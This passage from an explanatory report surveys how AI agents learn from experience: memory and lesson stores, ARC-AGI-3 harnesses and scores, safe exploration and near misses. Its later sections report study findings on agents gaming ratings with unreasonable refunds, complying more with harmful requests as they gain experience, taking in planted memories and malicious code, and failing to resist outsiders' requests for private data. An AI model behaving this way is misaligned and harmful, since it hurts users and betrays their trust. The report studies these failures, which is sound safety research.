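On 684 web tasks, the lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%. Its success rate was 42.1% when it was shown whole records of past tasks instead, and 44.1% when it was given reusable routines extracted from them. The lessons improved two other models by 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. In the cost model, if all failures are equally bad, Gemini's improvement corresponds to q ≈ 0.14, since the lessons lowered its failure rate by 8.3 points, from 59.5% to 51.2%. When the agent made five attempts at each task and compared them before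 writing its lessons, its success rate reached 51.8%.

Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. However, its success rate fell to 44.4% when it used lessons from four earlier tasks instead of one. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons conflict or add noise.

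Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, instead put a growing playbook into the model's input. They had noticed that a model asked to rewrite all its notes after every task can lose most of them. In one run, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

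The ACE method stores lessons as separate items. It uses language models in three roles: doing the task, drawing lessons from the result, and turning those lessons into small additions or corrections. Ordinary software merges the changes, so one bad rewrite cannot erase the other lessons. Each item also has counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates everyday apps through code, ACE raised the average of four success measures from 42.4% to 56.1%. An earlier method that also kept notes reached 51.9%. The agent could improve without being given correct answers because it could see whether its code ran. In a financial labelling task with no such feedback, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. When the researchers supplied the correct answers, accuracy reached 76.7%.

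Later work has focused on keeping lessons specific and applying them in the right situations. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes robot lessons with three parts: a condition, a mistake to avoid and a remedy. For the delivery robot, these might be a locked main door with an empty lobby, pushing the door repeatedly, and going to the side entrance. A language model prunes the store, because duplicates and vague advice such as "verify before grasping" otherwise crowd out useful lessons. The model can use counts of how often each lesson came up and how often it helped, but a lesson about a rare situation will have low counts however good it is.

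Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found that a lesson from one family of programming tasks could harm work on another. Their agent tests each proposed lesson, stores it by family, and retrieves it only for tasks in that family. Over 27 series of tasks, it scored 0.055 higher on average than an agent that never updated its memory and 0.063 higher than one that used every lesson for all families, so using lessons for all families was slightly worse than never updating the memory.

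The gains can be large when feedback is reliable. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent received verdicts on its work and corrections afterwards, and stored the lessons outside the model. With Mistral Large, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as an agent with a fixed reference store. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

### When notes do not help

An agent may remember a failure in detail without understanding it. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents reached dead ends in visual puzzles by using up the free holes they needed later. In all 24 of their summaries, the agents blamed problems such as a click that had not registered, and never noticed that the holes had run out. None of the 126 retries succeeded, whichever kind of memory the agents used, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. The robot agents in *LEAF* also kept repeating failed choices.

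An agent can also have the right information and not act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), this happened about half the time. Other agents rely on their notes too much. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that web agents using ReasoningBank sometimes followed a slightly unsuitable lesson instead of what was on the page, and so took extra steps or stopped too early.

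Comparisons of many memory systems show no clear winner. *EvoMemBench* (2026) tested 15 methods and found that none worked consistently, and that simply giving the model a long history was still highly competitive. In *Memory as Belief* (2026), several memory methods did worse than no memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes linking memories to the evidence behind them, which in the mug example would let the agent check its explanation against what had happened.

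*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) comes closest to testing requirement 8. In each puzzle, the agent must work out a rule that turns one grid into another. Over 200 rounds, 25 rules each come up eight times, often after gaps of about 30 rounds. The grid is new every time, so the agent can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer.

The agent loses one point for each wrong answer or worked demonstration, and 16 points if it fails a puzzle. After the 200 rounds, Lenton and colleagues tested each agent on new grids for the same rules and compared the points it lost with those lost by an identical agent whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. The share of points saved corresponds to q in the cost model.

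| What the agent could reuse | Saved by Qwen3.5-9B | Saved by GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Notes it chose to write | −1% | 25% |
| Notes, with expert instructions on what to store | 3% | 74% |
| The demonstrations it had paid for | 37% | 44% |
| Demonstrations and a checked program for each rule | 65% | 81% |

Without expert instructions, both agents saved less than a simple program that stored the demonstrations and replayed them. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but its harness showed the model only six notes at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known, so the right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns.

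GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, made no measurable savings in any of three harnesses with their standard instructions, although it was told that puzzles would return. In one harness, notes lasted beyond the session only if the agent marked them as global, which it never did. The model's savings reached between 62% and 72% only when Lenton and colleagues told it to write a program for each rule, check it and store it.

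Every puzzle also carried a label that identified its rule, so the agents did not have to recognize a returning situation by themselves.

### Changing the weights between encounters

The alternative to writing notes is to train the model itself between encounters, but notes are faster. An agent can write a note after a single failure and use it on the next attempt, whereas training takes computation and usually many more attempts.

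GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models, shows why one attempt may not be enough. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the method scores each one against the group:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward of the group

It then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. With only one attempt, the reward equals the average, so the advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 attempts fail equally badly. A software agent can often restart a task in a fresh copy of its environment, but the delivery robot would need a simulation of the door.

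The robot could also turn one recorded failure into many practice tasks. A simulator might vary the time of day, the kind of lock and the people in the lobby, so that a single encounter produces 200 training runs. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes several similar methods, known as test-time training. Some train on related problems, and others generate variants of inputs the model is uncertain about. However, most discard their changes to the model afterwards, so the agent would have to train again when the situation returned.

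A lesson can last in the model's weights or in a written note. A lesson in the weights needs no retrieval and takes up no space in the model's input, but later training can overwrite it. A note stays as written unless it is deleted, and people can read and correct it, but it only has an effect if the harness retrieves it.

How widely a lesson applies depends on what the tasks have in common. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave an agent 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Each task came up once per run. The agent's score on a task came from 16 attempts, and it learned from the results only after all 16. It kept records of past attempts in its input instead of writing lessons.

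| How the agent adapted | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Weights only (GRPO) | 37.0% |
| Records only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

With the records, the agent didn't have to keep looking up how the apps or the code worked. But the records also led it to skip useful checks, and on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without trying a query first. Adding GRPO, which trains the model's weights, restored these checks. Another training method lowered the success rate to 27.1% when used alone, so changing the weights doesn't always help.

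Lenton and colleagues found the opposite ranking on puzzles with entirely new rules, where none of the methods based on notes or programs saved anything measurable. They then trained Qwen between rounds to imitate how GLM would have responded in the situations Qwen had reached. This saved 57% on returning rules and 29% on new ones. When GLM wrote notes for Qwen instead, and both had the expert instructions, Qwen saved 34% on returning rules and nothing measurable on new ones.

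The likely explanation is that Mirtaheri and colleagues' tasks shared facts, such as how a particular app works, which a record can supply, while new puzzles share only general skills. Before training, Qwen solved 31 of 100 new puzzles without the harness but only 18 with it, so some of what it learned was how to operate the harness. After training, it solved 47 to 52 with the harness, which is more than the 31 it first solved without it, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

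The main difficulty for an agent in the open world is finding a teacher. Lenton and colleagues' training depended on a stronger model that could already solve most of the puzzles, and their attempts without one failed. An agent in a situation outside its design scope may have no such model to imitate.

### The debate over continual learning

These methods relate to a wider disagreement about whether today's models need a better way to learn on the job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language-model agents as using experience and feedback to update the harness's stored state, the model's weights or both, so that the agent performs better later without losing earlier abilities.

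The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models' inability to learn on the job was a huge bottleneck. Patel thought people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A language model may come to understand a user's preferences during a session, but it loses that understanding when the session ends. Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving notes for the next. He gave even odds that an AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

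In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that developers had barely tried. They can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of context, build tools for it, and restart it from the same state as often as they like. Companies spend years training employees, but few have invested anything comparable in an AI system. Mowshowitz agreed that continual learning was unsolved but expected a solution sooner than Patel did.

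Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the gap between people and models was one of degree. In his view, people notice whether something went well and update efficiently, and reinforcement learning could do the same, but models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each update. He added that other weaknesses mattered more for many useful tasks, including programming. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

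More recent experiments give both sides some support. In November 2026, Lenton and colleagues wrote that they expect the harness to become mainly a way to train the model inside it, rather than to keep accumulating files. On new puzzles, Qwen gained nothing measurable from a stronger model's notes but a good deal from training, which fits Patel's saxophone comparison. Mowshowitz's reply fits their results on returning puzzles, where better instructions were enough to make GPT-6 Luna's notes useful. They acknowledge that they mostly tested small models on the easiest version of the puzzles.

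Mirtaheri and colleagues' results, from the same month, support keeping experience in the model's input and using training as a supplement. A good note may be enough for an agent that meets the same kind of locked door again, even if the model never learns the way a new employee does. If the next obstacle is a broken lift, the agent will need a more general skill, and the evidence that it can learn one from notes is much weaker.

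## Measured learning speed in unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that measures how quickly an agent learns rules it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests and competitions, released it in March 2026. Leading models scored below 1% that spring, and one reached 100% in November. The models had improved, but their scores also depended heavily on how much of a game they could keep in memory while playing.

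### Levels that share their rules

The benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player is not told what the actions do, what the colours mean or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has little to rely on except basic ideas about objects, shapes and motion.

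Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of the game ls20, in which the player carries a symbol to a goal and has to make it match a target. On level 2, the player must rotate the symbol and can refuel only once at each station. Level 3 adds an object that changes the symbol's colour, and on level 5 the object that rotates the symbol moves around. According to *Memento 3* (2026), the last level hides everything outside the player's immediate surroundings.

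Each level is therefore an encounter with a comparable but not identical situation, as in requirement 8, and *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the levels this way. When a new level loads, the agent has to decide which of its beliefs hold throughout the game and which were true only of the previous level. One agent cleared the first level of a game on the theory that it could push the boxes, then failed the second by relying on the same theory.

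The foundation paid members of the public to try each game without instructions. Ten people attempted each one, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its annual competition.

### Counting actions

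The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the agent with people who were also playing for the first time. If h is the number of actions the median person needed to finish a level, and a is the number the agent needed, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

*Memento 3* writes the formula this way. The formula in the benchmark paper also squares the 1.15, which would allow scores up to 132%, but that paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

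If people finish a level in 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as people scores 1%, and a level it never finishes counts as zero. Only actions in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

The score for a whole game is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, and the agent matches people on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

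(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15 = 47%

A further cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. In this example, the score could not exceed 10/15, or 67%.

The weights favour an agent that experiments early and uses the results later. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as people on level 1 and matches them on every other level loses less than 7 percentage points, compared with 33 if the slow level is level 5.

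A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. But a score of 100% doesn't mean zero regret, because the people in the comparison were still learning. The foundation separately estimates the fewest actions a player would need if they already knew the rules. The extra actions a player takes on a first attempt are the ones needed to learn those rules.

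### Scores in 2026

When the benchmark launched in March, ARC Prize (2026) reported a frontier AI score of 0.26%. Of the four models listed in the benchmark paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported little change in May. Scores then rose quickly, as shown in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and its running list, *Results*. ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports several of the scores below in *ARC Prize 2026*.

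| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So far, only a few companies' models have high scores. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6% in October.

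### What the two harnesses keep

The table's columns differ in what information from earlier in the game the model can use. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the Standard harness as one that carries forward notes chosen by the model. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and, when the conversation grows too long, replaces it with a summary (called compaction).

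OpenAI drew attention to the difference in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did unexpectedly badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit within that limit. People need about 50 actions to complete one level of the game vc33, so an agent that played equally well would lose the start of the level before reaching the end.

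When OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and used compaction, without changing the model itself, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also produced a sixth as much text.

For GPT-6 Astra, the harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. In the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the Provider Adapter, it scored above 98% at both settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none". The adapter presumably had little private reasoning to retain at that setting, so much of the gain must have come from the other things it preserves. Neither company has published a test that separates these effects.

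GPT-6.2 Astra solved nearly every game with the adapter, so its lower score in the Standard harness was not due to an inability to work out the rules. In that harness, it had to predict which discoveries it would need later and write them down. GPT-6 Luna had a similar difficulty with Lenton and colleagues' puzzles, where it never marked a note as permanent. Writing useful notes also seems to be a partly separate skill from learning games, because Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Astra in the Standard harness and slightly worse with the adapter.

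The more relevant column depends on how soon a situation returns. A delivery robot that meets three locked doors in one morning can keep its reasoning between them, as the adapter does. If the next locked door comes a month later, the conversation containing that reasoning will probably be over, and the robot will depend on what it or its harness stored. In that case, the Standard score may be the better guide.

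The two harnesses also caused confusion about the rate of progress. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had used the adapter. The comparable scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

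### Writing the rules as a program

ARC Prize found that Astra converted each game into compact symbolic rules. It invented a shorthand for these rules and used it to track the game and plan moves.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that has a model do something similar in a more disciplined way. The model writes a program that predicts what the screen will show after each action, and the harness helps it test and use the program:

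1. The model writes or revises the program to match what it believes about the game.
2. The harness replays every past move through the program and lists the ones it gets wrong.
3. The model sets a target, and the harness searches within the program for a sequence of actions that reaches it. This uses up no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the rest and returns control to the model.

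In ls20, for example, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue when the player touched an unfamiliar object. The harness stopped, and the model had a specific error to explain.

Schema can use a discovery on the next move because it searches the corrected rules directly, whereas WorldCloner's neural network needed thousands of trips to act on a corrected rule.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, a general programming harness that also let it keep notes and run code. With Schema, it finished all 25 games instead of 14, and used 57% as many actions as people did. The other models that Zeng and colleagues tested scored 34 to 41 percentage points higher with Schema than in their own programming harnesses.

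Zeng and colleagues removed the parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking while a plan runs | 52.4% |

In one game level, the player has to fit together pieces with connectors. When the model had its rules in prose, it kept going back over how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions. It took 279 when it had a program, which let it list the possible arrangements.

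Replaying past moves keeps a system from losing what it learned earlier when it learns something new. In a game about mirrors, the version without replay revised its program to fit the current level. The revision improved its predictions for that level, but the share of all past moves it reproduced fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Replay would have exposed this forgetting immediately.

A correct set of rules is not enough for efficient play. On level 5 of ls20, the version without search had a program that matched all 252 moves it was checked against, but the model had to work out its routes itself. It took 233 actions, while the complete version took 65.

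Removing the check on each prediction caused the largest loss. On level 2 of ls20, the model's plan relied on the refuelling stations being reusable. After the first prediction failed, the model continued with the plan for another 42 actions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

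Schema's scores should be read with some caution because they come from the public games. The foundation considers those games easier and refuses to publish official scores on them, since a developer can adapt a harness to games it has seen. In one of the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. But Schema also did well on two other sets of games, including MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms. In one room, after about 2,600 actions, it learned that the player slides on ice until something stops the slide or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a new room with an ice maze, found a 38-step route by searching its program, and followed it without any wrong predictions.

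### Competition agents on one graphics processor

The foundation's competition tests agents on hidden games under much tighter limits than commercial models face. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that each entry gets one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. The paper's agent scored 16.53.

In a preview competition in 2025, the winning agent scored 12.58%. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen and tried as many of them as possible, as a way to win by chance. By mid-2026, the leading entry, from the team Tufa Labs, used a small language model that wrote and ran Python code as it played. When its input filled up, it deleted the oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse.

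*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The system learns each game only through its input and its own files, with no training on the test games. It tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. These files remain available when older parts of the conversation no longer fit in the model's input. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

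Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%, Faisal reports, and no one won the $700,000 grand prize. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for a research paper. Their agent keeps a complete record of what it has seen and done and searches it with code, so it doesn't have to predict what it will need later, which was the difficulty with self-chosen notes. A robot that runs for years would have a much longer record to search than an agent that plays one game.

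### Differences from situations in the open world

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 might partly reflect practice on similar games. The private games use largely different mechanics from the public ones, so an agent can't rely on memorized solutions. But a developer could train a model on thousands of similar invented games, which would resemble the broad training that AdA received. The Decoder reports a possible sign of this in Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move. On a puzzle with a less familiar combination of mechanics, it scored lower than its predecessor. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that these results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

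Failure in the games is also harmless. A player can restart a level at any time, so a fatal mistake only wastes actions. The games therefore barely test Wray and colleagues' first two requirements, surviving and coping with irreversible events. DiG-bench, another set of games on which Zeng and colleagues evaluated Schema, tests them slightly more because it gives players few lives. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra lost 34 lives across 21 games with Schema and 96 without it. Schema made the agent more careful, but a robot with one body would not survive long at either rate.

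The rules of each game are fixed and involve no chance, as ARC Prize acknowledges. A single failed prediction therefore shows that the agent has a rule wrong, which is not true of a locking schedule that staff follow loosely. The games also pause while the agent thinks, but a car approaching a tow truck has to respond in time.

Finally, each level immediately follows the last, and a player has to remember what it learned between levels but never between games. Lenton and colleagues tested memory between games by giving Kimi K3.1 Pro a series of ARC-AGI-3 games, some of which came back later. In a final test, replaying stored demonstrations saved 13% of the cost on games the agent had seen before and nothing on new ones.

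## Wrong lessons and dangerous practice

A player in ARC-AGI-3 can restart a level after a fatal mistake, but a robot usually can't, so two of Wray and colleagues' requirements conflict. The first rules out adapting through repeated exposure where one failure could be fatal, but the eighth is that the agent should improve from a few exposures.

Learning faster reduces the danger of practice but doesn't remove it. If each attempt at a new response has a 10% chance of destroying the robot, a robot that needs five attempts to find a good response has a 59% chance of surviving them all. A robot that needs two has an 81% chance.

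*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to distinguish them. It can learn which is which only by trying one, and that choice can't be undone. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without some other source of information.

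The agent can meet both requirements only if it can learn from an encounter without risking disaster. It might learn from close calls, simulations or other agents' experience, or it might ask for help.

### Learning from near misses

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz studied how organizations learn from rare events. They suggested treating events that almost happened as extra data. Airlines, for example, have few collisions to study but many more near-collisions. However, a near miss is ambiguous, because it shows both that a collision could have happened and that the existing precautions worked.

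Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret near-misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants rated the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed.

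In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive, even though everyone had the same information about the risk.

Such escapes are weak evidence about the risk, since a rover that breaks down in 20% of storms still survives three in a row about half the time.

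A reinforcement learning agent makes the same mistake if its only penalty is for collisions, because it then treats a close pass as a success. Designers can avoid this by also penalizing small gaps and hard braking. If one close pass in 50 ends in a collision, the agent then learns from about 50 close passes for every crash. But it is difficult for designers to define "close" for a situation they did not foresee. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that robots' records distinguish warnings, human takeovers and recoveries from ordinary successes and failures, so that later training can use them.

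### Simulations and other agents' experience

In a simulation, a robot can fail thousands of times without harm, but it may learn to exploit the simulation's errors. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, demonstrated this with a toy problem in which an action of size a has the result

a − 0.35a²

They built a simple model from small actions only, for which the squared term hardly matters. An action of 0.1 gives 0.097, but an action of 1 gives 0.65. After a search that queried the model 256 times, the chosen policy's success rate was about 41 percentage points higher in the model than in reality. Testing the policy on new simulated trials did not help, because every trial contained the same error. A simulator is therefore least reliable for situations that break its designers' assumptions.

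An agent can also learn from another agent's failures without first making the same mistakes itself. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a company's report on its own health assistant, tested assistants on emails in which outsiders asked for private information or commitments. A procedure rewrote the instructions for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, based on that model's failures. The researchers then gave the new instructions unchanged to a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The larger model's violation rate fell from 69.0% to 17.9% of attacks, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 19.5% to 64.4%.

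### Asking for help or holding back

Plaut and colleagues address Heaven or Hell by giving the agent a mentor who shows it what to do when it asks. They proved that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the mentor is always available, that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one situation applies to similar ones.

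This is a guarantee about the long run. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on total regret over T steps grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Dividing by T gives the average loss per step. Halving this average takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times as many for n = 1 and about four million times as many for n = 10.

In practice, the agent also has to know when to ask. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

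The researchers then let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules did better: asking when the agent gave no action a high probability, and deciding at random at every time step whether to ask. The random rule probably works because the agent spends longer on levels where it has missed the coin, which gives it more chances to ask. As Plaut notes, this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. An agent heading for a cliff would need to ask sooner. A helper can also be wrong, like the remote worker who misjudged the Austin school bus.

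If nobody is available, the agent can stop. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks and told them when they should quit. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The researchers did not test a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the whole gain. Quitting also fails requirement 7, and the agent learns little about what would have worked.

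In later theoretical work, Plaut and Liaw show how an agent without a mentor can explore cautiously. It tries its normal policy in situations close to familiar ones, avoids those that turn out badly, and uses a safe fallback everywhere else. Suppose a robot gains 10 points by crossing a level floor, and each degree of slope can reduce this by at most 2. Any ramp of less than 5 degrees is then worth trying. The method assumes that rewards don't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, so it would not protect a robot at the edge of a staircase.

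### How a few cases mislead

An agent that survives its first encounters may still learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a good response works 99% of the time and a bad one 70%. If a new response is equally likely to be either, one success raises the probability that it is good from 50% to only 59%. An agent that then repeats the response whenever the situation returns relies on very little evidence.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. It gives the example of a simulated customer-service agent that handled 100 rounds of requests and stored its experiences. The agent's safety was stable until about round 60, then collapsed. In the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

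The same study gave seven leading models records of past actions and ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. On average, the models made choices that harmed users or businesses in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no records. One medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. Telling the models to treat the records as references, not rules, reduced the rate to 51.4%.

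A single case can also leave the cause of an outcome unclear. Suppose a door opens for the robot at noon on a Tuesday, when the lobby is empty and the robot has just swiped a card. Any one or more of these four features could matter, which gives 15 possible explanations. March and colleagues recommended looking for several interpretations of the same event. The robot could store "the card may open this door" alongside the other explanations, and choose a harmless way to tell them apart next time.

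### False and planted memories

Wrong lessons are common in current memory systems. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) removed one claim at a time from the stored knowledge of four systems. They ran later tasks five times with and without each claim, and counted a claim as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for its effect lay entirely below zero. Depending on the system and the tasks, 12% to 33% of claims were harmful. Some relied on information no longer available, some did not suit later tasks, and others were out of date.

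Such errors can have large effects. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks after the researchers added noise to its initial memory, even though the memory then stayed fixed.

A false lesson can also produce evidence for itself. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a stored rule influences the agent's actions, and the agent later infers the same rule from the records of those actions. For example, a robot that believes the side entrance is always locked will stop trying it. Its records will then show only deliveries through the main door, and it may conclude again that the main door is the only way in. Deleting the original rule leaves these records in place.

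Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store what happened but discard the advice drawn from it after each task. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On household tasks with one model, the agent succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 84.7% when it kept its inferred rules. The method only weakens the cycle, because the records still influence later advice. The evidence that the cycle occurs is correlational.

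Other people may also plant false memories or unsafe tools on purpose. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents were susceptible to contaminated memories and biased user feedback. Shao and colleagues offered agents software projects to turn into tools, with malicious code hidden in the projects. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of them. When the researchers told it to check each project's safety, it refused 69.0%.

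Stored lessons don't always do damage. In *Learning on the Job*, an agent could solve 13 tasks without a memory. It still solved 11 of them after learning from verdicts on its work and 10 after learning from corrections. These losses are small enough to be due to chance. But the feedback in that test was always correct.

### Safety that declines with experience

Even accurate lessons from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models gather experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven complied more often than before. In one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the longer input was not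 the main cause.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to the agents' records of successful experience, which contain mostly ways to complete tasks and little about when to refuse. No model returned to its original level of safety as it gained more experience. Storing refusals as well reduced the problem, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update their own instructions, memories or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The learning agents completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none. This safety gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the tests, since they searched for ones that only the learning agents would fail. Across all 3,435 test versions they tried, the learning agents failed 32% and the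 others 24%. These rates also come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. The agent could then reuse the tool in later tasks where privacy mattered more. Once such a mistake is in a tool, the agent may repeat it without reconsidering the decision.

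### Learning to cheat from one example

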